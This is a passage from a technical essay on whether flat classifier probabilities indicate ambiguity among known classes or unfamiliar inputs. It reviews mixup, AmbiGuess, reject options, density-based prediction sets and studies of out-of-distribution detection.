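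Mixup trains a classifier to give mixed outputs for mixed inputs, but its probabilities don't always match label frequencies. In the example with inputs of −1 and 1, *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* shows that the ordinary solution, a curve through 1/4 and 3/4, is no longer the best one under mixup. Mixup adds blended inputs between −1 and 1 whose targets lie on a straight line, while the logistic model can only produce a curve. The ordinary curve is further from 0.5 than the line is, so the best compromise is a flatter curve, with both outputs closer to 0.5 than the labels justify.

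In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found a similar effect in a large network. They made 20 blends of each of 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, with the blending weight λ running from 0 to 1. An ordinary network's outputs had low entropy throughout, even for images that were half one class and half another. A network trained with mixup had higher entropy almost everywhere, including for images with hardly any blending. An ordinary network may therefore not split its output between classes when an image mixes them, and a mixup network may split its output even when the image isn't mixed.

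The higher entropy also makes unseen classes harder to detect. When Pinto and colleagues tested how well networks separate CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, mixup lowered the AUROC from 0.96 to 0.88. *On Mixup Training* (2019) had reported that mixup networks were noticeably less confident on unseen classes and random noise, but Pinto and colleagues argue that this is not an advantage because the networks are also less confident on familiar images.

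RegMixup, the method Pinto and colleagues propose, adds an ordinary loss on unblended images. Tuning then favoured much stronger blending, with most shares near 0.5. Entropy stayed low for nearly unblended images and rose for blends, and the AUROC for house numbers recovered to 0.97. Pinto and colleagues describe the heavy blends as mimicking out-of-distribution samples, even though each target is a mixture of two known classes. After such training, a classifier could plausibly respond with high entropy to either an out-of-distribution image or a mixture of known classes.

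In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) showed 81 participants 2,070 blended CIFAR-10 images, told them which two classes each image contained, and asked them to estimate each class's share. The typical estimate for an even blend was close to 50/50, but estimates varied widely between images. One even blend of a bird and a cat got an average estimate of 99% bird. For that image, an output of (0.5, 0.5) would match mixup's formula but not people's perception of the image.

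### Generating ambiguous digits and clothes

To test how classifiers treat ambiguity, researchers need images whose ambiguity was established without a classifier. Such images are scarce in ordinary test sets; Weiss and colleagues found few even among the MNIST digits with the highest entropy. An earlier dataset, Ambiguous-MNIST, relied on classifiers. According to *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), its makers generated images between two digits, sampled labels from an existing network's softmax output, and filtered and sorted the results using uncertainty measures, including entropy. Using that dataset to test whether entropy detects ambiguity would be partly circular. Weiss and colleagues also report that 37% of its supposedly ambiguous images have unambiguous labels.

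Their alternative, AmbiGuess, uses autoencoders. An autoencoder has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code, here two numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the image from the code. In an autoencoder for all ten digits, codes between those of a 0 and a 7 may fall in the region for 4 and produce a clear 4 instead of an image between 0 and 7. So the researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each pair of classes.

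They also added a discriminator, a second network whose feedback pushes the codes of the two classes into separate clusters, for example around (−3, 0) and (3, 0). Few training images have codes near (0, 0), so the decoder tends to turn codes there into images with features of both classes. The discriminator also supplies the label by estimating how well a code fits each cluster. Dividing each estimate by their sum gives probabilities such as 0.54 for a 0 and 0.46 for a 5.

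To get varied images, AmbiGuess divides the gap between the clusters into a grid and discards cells whose centre is not ambiguous enough. It then samples most often from cells where a small change in the code makes a large change in the image. The researchers trained 20 autoencoders per pair and dropped those that failed quality checks. One check required the discriminator to pick the right class for more than 90% of ordinary images.

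They produced 20,000 ambiguous training images and 10,000 test images for each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. (Weiss, Gómez and Tonella's published description of the digit set, *Mnist-Ambiguous*, lists only 10,000 training images.) In the test images, the two class probabilities differ by at most 0.25, so the most lopsided label is (0.625, 0.375).

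Weiss, Gómez and Tonella looked through 300 random test images from each set. Some digits worked well, such as a 0 whose upper part was also the bar of a 7. Others failed, including a 0 with a faint line inside it that led the discriminator to give a high probability to 1. The clothes are less convincing because few things could be either a shoe or a bag, and the researchers warn users that these images do not resemble real photographs. They left a full study with human judges for future work, so the label probabilities are the discriminator's estimates, not measured human disagreement.

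### What happens when the mixtures are new

Weiss and colleagues tested four architectures: a simple convolutional network, a fully connected one, a DenseNet, and a network that adds three layers to the features of a ResNet-50. They trained each on ordinary images alone and on ordinary plus ambiguous images. Averaged over the four architectures, the results for the ambiguous test images were:

| Test images | Ambiguous images in training | Top label correct | Correct label in top two | Top two are the right pair | Mean entropy |
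|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | yes | 53% | 98% | 95% | 1.22 |
| Digits | no | 42% | 64% | 32% | 0.73 |
| Clothes | yes | 51% | 94% | 87% | 1.33 |
| Clothes | no | 32% | 49% | 14% | 1.05 |

When the training data included ambiguous images, the networks behaved almost as the log-loss argument predicts. Their top label was right about half the time, as expected for a near tie, and their top two classes were nearly always the right ones. Accuracy on ordinary digits was 97% with or without the ambiguous images in training.

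When the networks were trained without ambiguous images, their two leading classes were the right pair of digits for only 32% of the images, compared with the 2% expected from choosing a pair at random. Entropy also fell, so the networks were more confident as well as less accurate. They had learned each digit separately, and training had given them no target for a shape halfway between two digits.

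An input that mixes features of several classes is itself unfamiliar if the training set contained no such mixtures. Weiss and colleagues warn that, without ambiguous training images, the digit set's test images cause both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The same problem probably affects many natural images. *Ambiguous Images with Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* presents noisy video stills that people often can't classify with certainty, and reports that models trained on standard benchmarks perform poorly on such data. For a skin classifier, the mixed-input reading would be stronger if the training set included borderline lesions, which the competition's test set left out.

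### Which detectors respond to ambiguity

Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 detectors, using networks trained with the ambiguous images. Each detector had to separate ordinary images from ambiguous, corrupted, adversarial or "invalid" ones. The invalid images were clothes given to a digit classifier and digits given to a clothing classifier, so they belonged to unseen classes, though ones very different from the training classes.

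Four detectors use a single softmax output: its highest probability, its entropy, the gap between its two highest probabilities, and one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. Four more use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and three use an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks. Dissector trains a small classifier on each layer and checks whether the layers support the final prediction.

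The other four test for unusual inputs. One measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the image. The remaining three (LSA, DSA and MDSA) compare the network's internal features for the input with those for training images. MDSA, for instance, measures the distance from the input's features to the typical features of its predicted class, allowing for how much that class's features vary.

| Detector | Ambiguous digits | Clothes given to digit classifier | Ambiguous clothes | Digits given to clothing classifier |
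|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Highest probability | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Dropout, predictive entropy | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble, predictive entropy | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Dissector | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Autoencoder error | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| LSA | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
| DSA | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.90 |
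| MDSA | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.95 |

These AUROCs support the view that near-uniform outputs signal features of several classes. Softmax entropy scored 0.97 at separating ambiguous digits from ordinary ones, but only 0.79 for clothes given to the digit classifier. MDSA scored 0.31 on the ambiguous digits and 0.98 on the clothes. It also did better than entropy on corrupted digits (0.87 against 0.78) and adversarial ones (0.94 against 0.79).

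An AUROC of 0.31 means that MDSA usually rated ambiguous digits as more typical than ordinary ones. Weiss and colleagues take this as confirmation that such scores detect only out-of-distribution inputs, since the ambiguous images were in-distribution by design. The same method generated the ambiguous training and test images, which may also have lowered the AUROC by giving the test images unusually close matches in the training set. MDSA might rate a naturally ambiguous digit, written by a person, as less typical.

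The result for entropy also depends on the study's design. The ambiguous images were made to be near-ties between classes, and the networks were trained on thousands like them, which is about the easiest case for entropy. Entropy still tended to be higher for unseen classes than for ordinary digits, with a score of 0.79. The appendix lists identical detector averages for all four architectures, so it can't show whether the pattern depends on the type of network.

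*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) uses real photographs instead, and counts a photograph as ambiguous if annotators did not all choose the same class. On ImageNet, the methods ranked differently at detecting ambiguous photographs than at matching how much annotators disagreed. A method that is good at detecting ambiguous images may therefore be worse at estimating how evenly annotators' choices are split among the classes.

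### How many classes share the probability

Even the best of these results concern ambiguity between two classes, while a near-uniform output spreads the probability over all the classes. An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 3.32 bits for a uniform output over ten classes.

Weiss and colleagues do not state whether their entropies are in bits or nats, but they are probably in bits. The labels of the ambiguous test images have entropies between 0.95 and 1 bit, which is 0.66 to 0.69 nats. DenseNet and ResNet-50, the two architectures that found the right pair most reliably, had mean entropies of 0.96 and 0.99 on digits and 0.98 and 1.01 on clothes. A nearly perfect classifier would produce values like these in bits, but much lower ones in nats.

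In bits, the average entropies of 1.22 for digits and 1.33 for clothes correspond to about 2.3 and 2.5 effective classes. Some of the excess over two seems to come from the networks rather than the images, since the simple convolutional network had an entropy of 1.48 on the same digits for which DenseNet had 0.96. If the figures were in nats, 1.22 would correspond to 3.4 effective classes, still far from ten. The AmbiGuess results therefore support reading a two-way split as a sign of ambiguity, but none of the averages is close to the entropy of a uniform output.

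Mixup offers little more support for a ten-way mixture. The standard method blends two images, so its targets never cover more than two classes. In preliminary experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no further gain from blending three or more. *Embedding Space Interpolation Beyond Mini-Batch, Beyond Pairs and Beyond Examples* (2023) mixes more than two examples at once and reports fewer overconfident errors and better out-of-distribution detection. A network trained this way could learn to spread its probability over many known classes, but only because its developers trained it on such targets.

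By the log-loss argument, a classifier should spread probability evenly over ten classes only if images like the one in question carry all ten labels about equally often. An object that could be any of ten quite different things is hard to imagine. Weiss and colleagues point out that a vehicle might be ambiguous between a pick-up and an SUV, but hardly between an SUV and a bicycle, and that most pairs of classes in Fashion-MNIST allow no realistic ambiguity. An even split would be more plausible among ten similar classes, such as species of small brown bird.

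A multi-label image can more easily contain all ten classes. A photograph of a telephone keypad, for example, shows every digit from 0 to 9. But the photograph is also unlike the training images of a classifier trained on single digits, and the AmbiGuess results for classifiers trained without ambiguous images suggest that the output would be unreliable.

A more common cause may be an image with too little information. Suppose a photo of a lesion is so out of focus that it shows only a brown blur. If the training set contained similar blurs with all eight diagnoses in equal numbers, the best output would be 0.125 for each diagnosis. The lesion would belong to a known class, but the image wouldn't show the distinctive features of any class, so "mixed" would be a poor description of it.

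Human judgments of blended images suggest that people can see classes in an unclear image that are not there. In a small follow-up, Collins and colleagues asked eight people what others would see in 100 blends, without telling them the two classes. On average, they assigned 38.3% of the probability to classes that were not in the blend. If this share were spread equally over the eight other CIFAR-10 classes, the label for an even blend would have 2.7 bits of entropy, or about 6.6 effective classes. That is an upper limit, since people probably favoured some wrong classes over others, but it is much closer to uniform than the 1 bit of a mixup label.

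Accounting for people's uncertainty also helped in training. Collins and colleagues trained models on 7,000 ordinary images and 2,070 blends, then measured the loss against human labels for new images. The loss was 1.65 with mixup's labels and 1.78 with labels based on the shares that people had estimated. It fell to 1.48 when the labels spread some of the probability over all ten classes whenever people were unsure of their estimates.

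How well this explanation fits also depends on the number of classes. If a classifier knows only melanoma and mole, an even split is the uniform output, so a borderline lesion is enough to explain it. If it knows eight diagnoses and a lesion could equally be melanoma or keratosis, it should assign about 0.5 to each of those and almost nothing to the other six. If it instead assigns 0.125 to every diagnosis, a doctor should check whether the picture is in focus before supposing that the lesion resembles all eight.

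## The case that the probabilities alone cannot tell the two apart

Even if training made the classifier's probabilities exactly right for its known classes, a near-uniform vector could still come from either an input where several known classes overlap or one that resembles nothing in the training data. This follows from how Bayes' rule turns densities into class probabilities.

### What cancels in Bayes' rule

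The density f_k(x) measures how common inputs like x are among the members of class k. If class k makes up a fraction π_k of the training data, Bayes' rule gives

P(k | x) = π_k f_k(x) / (π₁ f₁(x) + … + π_K f_K(x)).

The denominator is the mixture density f(x), which measures how common inputs like x are in the training data as a whole. If every class density becomes a million times smaller, the numerator and denominator shrink by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. With three equally common classes, densities of (0.2, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.0000002, 0.0000001, 0.0000001) both give the vector (0.5, 0.25, 0.25).

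Class probabilities compare the class densities with one another, so any factor common to all of them cancels. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2018) argues that dividing by the mixture density hides how rare an input is, so even far from all the data the classifier still picks the most likely of several very unlikely classes.

A small example shows how much can cancel. Take three equally common classes in a plane, each a Gaussian cloud of points with unit variance, and put their centres at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The triangle's midpoint is equally far from all three centres. If that distance is r, each class has the density

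f_k = (1/2π) exp(−r²/2)

at the midpoint, and the probability vector there is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for every r.

| | Centres 1 unit from the midpoint | Centres 5 units from the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability vector at the midpoint | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) |
| Density at the midpoint | 0.097 | 0.0000006 |
| Share of a class's members farther from their centre than the midpoint is | 61% | 0.0004% |

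In the small triangle, an example at the midpoint would be an ordinary member of any of the three classes. In the large one, only about four members in a million lie as far from their own class's centre as the midpoint is, so a training set of a few thousand examples would probably contain none near the midpoint. The probability vector is the same in both triangles, so entropy, the highest probability and the gap between the top two probabilities are too, because they depend only on that vector.

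Both cases can also produce the same probabilities within a single classifier, so knowing the size of the triangle isn't always enough to tell them apart. Suppose the small triangle has a third feature with the same unit Gaussian distribution in every class, such as the brightness of the room in which a nurse photographed the lesion. This feature carries no information about the class, so it doesn't affect a perfect classifier's output. An input at the midpoint with a typical value of the feature gets (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). An input five units away along the third feature gets the same vector, although its density is about 270,000 times lower.

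Most points far from all three centres get a confident answer, so the example doesn't show that distant inputs usually get flat outputs. In the large triangle, moving 0.2 units from the midpoint towards one centre raises that class's probability to 0.69. In the small triangle, reaching 0.69 takes a full unit. *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems* (Guan and Tibshirani, 2019) illustrates confident answers to unfamiliar inputs with a logistic regression that separates two training classes almost perfectly. The model confidently assigns most test points from a very different distribution to one class. An input's rarity therefore can't be read from the probabilities, whether they are flat or confident.

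### Two reasons to refuse an answer

Researchers in pattern recognition worked on this problem long before deep networks. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow proposed that a classifier should refuse to answer when an error is too likely. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs C_r. Giving the most probable label has an expected cost of 1 − max P(k | x), so the classifier should refuse if

max P(k | x) ≤ 1 − C_r.

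Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999) point out in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* that C_r, the penalty for refusing, must be no greater than 1 − 1/K. The highest probability is never below 1/K, so with a larger penalty the rule would never refuse. For eight skin diagnoses, the limit is 0.875. As C_r falls below the limit, the rule refuses perfectly uniform outputs first.

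According to Dalitz (2009), in *Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers*, Chow's rule refuses as few inputs as possible for a given error rate. But Chow assumed that all the classes and their probabilities were known, which left a close call between classes as the only reason to refuse. Dubuisson and Masson added another in 1993. Their rule also refuses an input if its mixture density is too low:

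f(x) < C_D.

They called this a distance reject and Chow's refusal an ambiguity reject. They also considered a simpler measure of remoteness, the average distance from the input to its k nearest training examples.

In their own application, Boatas and colleagues set C_r to 0.3 and C_D to 0.02. With these values, Chow's rule would reject the midpoints of both triangles, since 1/3 is below 1 − C_r = 0.7, while the density rule would reject only the midpoint of the large triangle. The threshold of 0.02 has no general meaning, because densities depend on the units and the number of features. The midpoint of the large triangle meets both conditions, so the order of the checks matters too. Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012), in *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, note that the earliest combined rules checked for distance first.

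The application resembles the large triangle. Boatas and colleagues wanted to detect worn-out catalytic converters in cars, but they had sensor data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged to the legal emission limit, because ageing more on a test bench was too expensive. The two sets of measurements were well separated. A half-worn converter could fall in the gap between them, where the probabilities for "good" and "bad" may be nearly equal. An ambiguity reject would then suggest that the converter resembled both reference converters, although neither represented its state.

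The distance reject also had a weakness here, because it treated a half-worn converter, which still meets the limit, the same as one far worse than the worn reference. So the researchers marked out regions on either side of the "bad" class and gave each its own label. This worked because they knew roughly where the missing states would lie, whereas a dermatologist usually doesn't know where an unknown disease would lie. They had no road tests yet, so the example shows how the rules work but not how often they are right.

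Schuster observes that a system can find an outlier from the positions of the training inputs alone, but also needs their labels to find an ambiguous input. In the catalytic converter example, the gap would be visible even if nobody had recorded which measurements came from which converter. Dalitz adds that a threshold on class probabilities may catch some outliers, but only as a side effect.

A low top probability can also come from a model that is too simple for the true boundary between the classes. Hendrickx and colleagues include this as a second cause under ambiguity rejection. For example, a straight line can't separate two classes that curve around each other, however much training data there is. The model may then give nearly equal probabilities to an input that clearly belongs to one class.

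### Separate yes-or-no scores

A classifier that refuses to choose a class can record its reason, but its output could also express "several classes" or "none" directly. Le Capitaine and Frélicot count the possible answers for three classes. An ordinary classifier has three, one for each class, and Chow's rule adds "any of the three". Dubuisson and Masson's rule adds "none". A fully general rule can return any subset of the classes, including pairs and the empty set, which makes eight. Le Capitaine and Frélicot argue that scores without a fixed sum make it easier to separate ambiguous inputs from those far from every known class.

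One way to get such scores is to use the separate sigmoid outputs mentioned earlier,

s_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k)),

and train each one to answer yes or no to its own class. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, adopt this design because it can represent "none of the above".

The format allows that answer, but training on known classes doesn't teach the network to give it. The log-loss argument applies to each score separately, so the average loss for class k is lowest at s_k = P(k | x). If each training example has exactly one label, the ideal scores are therefore the same as the ideal softmax probabilities. They sum to one and equal 1/3 for each class at the midpoint of both triangles. Where there are no training examples, the loss sets no target, and the scores depend on how the network generalises.

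Separate scores have a clearer advantage for inputs that contain several classes at once. If pathologists recorded both diagnoses for every collision tumour, the ideal scores for melanoma and keratosis could both be close to 1. For a lesion that is certainly one or the other, and equally likely to be either, both scores should still be 0.5.

*DOC* (Shu, Xu and Liu, 2017) scores a document separately for each known topic and rejects it as belonging to an unseen topic if every score is below that topic's threshold. To set a topic's threshold, the method treats the scores of that topic's training documents as the lower half of a bell curve centred on 1, mirrors them to get the upper half, and calculates the standard deviation σ_k. The threshold is the larger of 0.5 and 1 − 3σ_k.

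In one experiment, they trained on 5 of 20 newsgroups and tested on all 20. They averaged the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, over the five known topics and the "reject" category. DOC's average was 82.3, or 75.9 with every threshold set to 0.5. The average for OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's open-set method developed from softmax classifiers, was 35.7. Low scores for all the known topics were evidently a useful sign of an unseen topic, even though training had set no target outputs for such documents.

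Shu and colleagues also criticise OpenMax for assuming that nearly equal logits indicate an unseen class, when the input may simply be hard to classify. The objection is fair, but it also applies to their own rule, DOC. A document that could equally belong to any of three known topics should ideally score 1/3 on each, and DOC would reject it as unseen because all three scores are below 0.5. Their experiments did not include a separate set of ambiguous documents, so they don't show how often this happens.

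Padhy and colleagues also tested scores based on distance. In their version,

s_k = 2 / (1 + exp(d_k)),

where d_k is the distance from the input's features to a learned centre for class k. A distance of zero gives a score of 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance grows. If the features were simply positions in the plane, all three scores would be 0.54 at the midpoint of the small triangle and 0.01 at the midpoint of the large one. Passing the same distances through softmax would give (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in both cases, because softmax keeps only their differences.

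Combining distances with separate scores gave the best-calibrated probabilities on corrupted images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the method had a poor AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution images, because misclassified images from known classes often got similarly low scores. It was also hard to train with as many classes as ImageNet has.

Even good separate scores lose their advantage if a user reduces them to one number. *SLOVA* (2022) points out that the highest score is misleading when two classes both score high, and instead uses the probability that the model returns one class and no other. If two classes score 0.9 each, the rest score 0, and the scores are independent, this probability is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for either class. If the two classes score only 0.1 each, it is still 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The low value is a good reason not to choose a single class in both cases, but only the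 full list of scores shows whether two classes fit or none does.

### Prediction sets built from densities

Hechtlinger and colleagues leave class probabilities aside and check the input against each class separately. They estimate the density f_k from some of the training examples of class k. They then use the remaining examples to find a threshold t_k that a share 1 − α of the class's members exceed. The prediction set is

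C(x) = {k : f_k(x) ≥ t_k}.

An ambiguous input passes the check for several classes and gets several labels, while an outlier fails them all and gets the empty set. For new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, the label set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

With α = 0.05, the threshold in either triangle is a density of 0.008, or a circle of radius 2.45 around each centre. The midpoint of the small triangle lies inside all three circles, so its prediction set contains all three classes. The midpoint of the large triangle lies outside every circle, so its prediction set is empty.

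Sets based on class probabilities can't make this distinction. A set that lists every class with a probability of at least 0.4 is empty at both midpoints, and lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it list all three classes at both. Hechtlinger and colleagues stress that the empty result is perverse for an ambiguous input, because the set is most likely to be empty when all the classes are equally probable, which is when it should list them all.

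They tested the density method on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, using 2,048 features from an existing network and a separate density estimate for each class. At α = 0.01, the method gave an empty set for all 100 images of random noise. On the same images, a standard classifier gave its top class an average probability of 0.08, which is low but about 80 times the uniform value of 0.001. At α = 0.5, the method also gave empty sets for eleven paintings by Jackson Pollock, whereas the standard classifier gave seven of them a probability above 0.5 for classes such as "ant" or "spider web".

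Their photograph of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston was a harder case. Boxing is not an ImageNet class, but the picture shares many features with the sports that are. The standard classifier gave "volleyball" a probability of 0.38, and its top five classes were all related to sport. The density method returned an empty set only when α reached about 0.55. At that setting, the method also excludes about 55% of each class's own members, so an empty set is weak evidence of an unseen class.

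The method has drawbacks on ordinary ImageNet pictures too. When Hechtlinger and colleagues set it to include the correct label half the time, it returned an empty set for 25% of the images and an average of 2.7 labels per image. Picking the class with the highest estimated density was correct for 72% of images, compared with 79% for the network that supplied the features. Checking each class separately discards information about how the classes differ.

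Guan and Tibshirani show that this loss can make a clear-cut input look ambiguous. In their example, two classes have ten features, of which the first separates the classes well and the other nine are the same noise in both. Many inputs get both labels, even with exact densities. If every feature has unit variance, a set that covers 95% of a class includes inputs up to a squared distance of 18.3 from its centre. The nine noise features contribute about 9 of this on average, so an input can be three standard deviations from the centre on the first feature and still fall in the set. With that feature alone, the limit would be 1.96 standard deviations. Class probabilities handle this example well because the contribution of the noise features cancels. The same cancellation hides outliers, so it makes sense to keep the probabilities and measure density as well.

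Their own method, BCOPS, compares each known class with the inputs that the classifier meets in use. For each class, it trains a second classifier to separate that class's training examples from a batch of unlabelled new inputs. This second classifier estimates

v_k(x) = f_k(x) / (f_k(x) + f_test(x)),

where f_test is the density of the new inputs. BCOPS includes class k in the set if v_k(x) is high enough by the standards of the class's own members. This is still a ratio, but the common size of the known densities no longer cancels, because f_test also includes inputs from unseen classes.

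Suppose an unseen class appears at the midpoint of the large triangle, with unit variance, and makes up 10% of new inputs. Then v_k is about 0.77 at a known class's centre and 0.00004 at the midpoint, so BCOPS would return an empty set there. The method needs a batch of new inputs that contains the unseen class. A hospital could collect one over several months, but would not have one for the classifier's first patient.

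All of these methods need to estimate how common the input is, which is hard to do for images. Later work tries to estimate this from the size of the logits or the density of a network's features. Other methods compare the outputs of several networks.

### When both readings are true

Density separates the two midpoints because the large triangle's midpoint is far from all the training data, but an unseen class can also lie close to that data. If the 10% class from the last example were centered on the small triangle's midpoint, among the overlapping known classes, its members near the midpoint would get near-uniform probabilities and an ordinary density of about 0.1. Neither a density threshold nor a density-based prediction set would reject them. By Bayes' rule, an input at the midpoint would have a 15% chance of belonging to the unseen class, compared with more than 99.99% in the large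 triangle. Both figures depend on how common the unseen class is and where its members lie, which a training set of known classes doesn't show.

An input can belong to an unseen class and also have features of several known classes. In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018), Lee and colleagues describe a classifier that knows two breeds of dog, the Pomeranian and the Welsh corgi, and two breeds of cat. A dachshund is new to it but shares features with both dogs. A pika, a small relative of the rabbit, is new in a broader sense because it is neither a dog nor a cat. Most detectors would call both animals "novel", but Lee and colleagues want a detector to label the dachshund "new dog" and the pika "new animal".

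Their top-down method arranges the known classes in a tree, with a small classifier at each branch point. For the dachshund, the classifier at "animal" might give dog 0.95 and cat 0.05, so the method moves on to "dog". If the classifier there gives the two breeds 0.52 and 0.48, the method stops and labels the dachshund "new dog". It stops when the KL divergence of the output from the uniform vector is below a threshold. The divergence is 0.83 in the first step and 0.0008 in the second. Each classifier is trained to give flat outputs for known classes outside its own branch, such as cats for the dog classifier.

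The flat output's position in the tree now shows something that a single vector over four breeds would not make explicit. But a dog that is half Pomeranian and half corgi could produce the same two outputs as the dachshund. Lee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with known classes that belong to more than one branch. If "sofa bed" is listed under both "sofa" and "bed", the classifier one level up may split its probability between them, and the method would wrongly report a new kind of furniture.

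Their main experiments used a method that adds a "new" class under every group, rather than relying on flat outputs alone. It trains these classes by temporarily removing known ones from the tree. For example, when "Persian cat" is removed, its images are used to train "new cat". The most accurate version also used the probabilities from the top-down classifiers as inputs. The researchers tuned each method to classify 50% of images from known classes correctly, then measured how often it placed an image from an unseen class in exactly the right group.

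| Images | Known classes | Groups | Earlier method | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 396 | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 40 | 21 | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 150 | 43 | 40.4% | 43.3% |

The gains are real, but the ImageNet figure shows how hard the task is with hundreds of groups. A wrong answer could still be informative, as when the combined method labeled a serval "cat" instead of the more specific "wildcat". Lee and colleagues did not report results for the top-down method alone, partly because its confidence threshold makes it hard to compare fairly with the other methods. The figures therefore don't show how reliably a flat output indicates a new subclass.

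A prediction set can also allow for both possibilities. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a "joker" symbol that stands for any label missing from the training data. Ordinary prediction sets list only known labels, so if half of all new inputs have unseen labels, the sets can't contain the correct label more than half the time, even if their target is 90%. The new method first tests whether the label is likely to be new, then builds a set of known labels and adds the joker if necessary.

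Xie and colleagues distinguish a new label from an outlier. They assume that all the inputs come from the same population, in which some classes are so rare that they happen not to appear in the training data. A rare skin disease fits this description, since a photograph of it need not look strange. For such a lesion, the set could be {melanoma, mole, joker}. A doctor would learn from it that melanoma and mole both remain possible, but that the disease may also be one missing from the training data.

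## The case that a classifier trained only on known classes cannot detect unseen ones

Measuring density as well as probability helps only if the network's features capture what makes an input unusual. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs can tell them apart without learning what distinguishes an airplane from both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes the usual way of detecting unseen classes "fundamentally flawed", and that changing the scoring rule cannot fix it. An earlier version, *Position* (2025), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML.

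### "Which label?" and "is this from elsewhere?"

Training pushes a classifier to separate its own classes, and it can use any feature that separates them. Suppose a network separates cats from dogs by how pointed the outline is, with pointedness as the cat logit and 0 as the dog logit. A cat with a pointedness of 3 gets a cat probability of 0.95. An airplane with sharp wings and a pointedness of 4 gets 0.98. That probability is reasonable for choosing between cat and dog, but it doesn't measure whether the picture shows either.

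Li and colleagues stress that unseen classes may be easy to distinguish from known ones. Dogs look nothing like cars or trucks, but training a classifier only on cars and trucks doesn't require it to learn the features that set dogs apart. Output-based detectors, such as entropy and the highest probability, measure uncertainty about which known label is right. Feature-based detectors measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training data. Li and colleagues view both quantities as stand-ins for the probability that the input comes from a different distribution, which is what we want to know.

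### Uncertain known inputs and confident unseen ones

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes but carry only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label photographs and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. The networks were much more uncertain about multi-label photographs than about other ImageNet photographs, and the AUROC for separating the multi-label photographs from those of unseen classes was only about 0.6.

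This result bears directly on which of the two readings is right, and it comes from real photographs rather than generated ones. However, it doesn't isolate near-uniform outputs, because a classifier shown a photograph with two valid labels should split the probability between two classes rather than spread it over a thousand.

A classifier can also give confident outputs for unseen classes. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate automobiles from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. Similarly, scores based on the outputs of larger networks trained on ImageNet could barely separate close-up pictures of striped textures from ImageNet photographs.

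To see how common such errors are, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three collections of unfamiliar images: ImageNet-OOD, textures, and wildlife photographs from iNaturalist. They set each threshold so that 95% of known images passed as known. When the score was the highest probability, an average of 66.5% of the unfamiliar images also passed. The averages for entropy and two scores computed from the logits were also above 60%. On ImageNet-OOD, using the highest probability, 83% of images passed with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56% passed with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 that learned its features from a vast range of images.

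They found a similar problem in text. BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, was right on 96.3% of familiar test pairs. At the same 95% setting, 95.0% to 95.7% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection built from image captions, passed as familiar. For QNLI, which is built from questions about Wikipedia articles, the figure is 83% to 88% in the detailed results but above 92% in the main text.

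Random guessing would pass 95% of unfamiliar inputs at this setting, so the SNLI result is no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data, so the classifier's high confidence on these pairs could be justified. The detector failed to flag text from a new source, but the test included no unseen class.

### Features that training leaves out

Feature-based detectors avoid confusing label uncertainty with unfamiliarity, but they can only use features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It classified about 95% of test images correctly, but its features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class average, a measure much like MDSA, separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

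*Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this loss could be severe for specialised classifiers. If every training image is a dermatoscope picture of skin, features that distinguish skin from everything else don't help to choose among the eight diagnoses. Cross-entropy training does nothing to preserve such features, and regularisation, which discourages complexity, tends to remove them.

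They measured the loss on eight specialised image collections, including tissue samples and satellite pictures. They used the effective rank, which is the exponential of an entropy, like the effective number of classes, but with each direction's share of the features' variance in place of each class's probability. The network had 2,048 features, but in six collections the effective rank was only 0.86 to 1.15 times the number of classes. Almost all the variation lay along directions that helped to separate the known classes.

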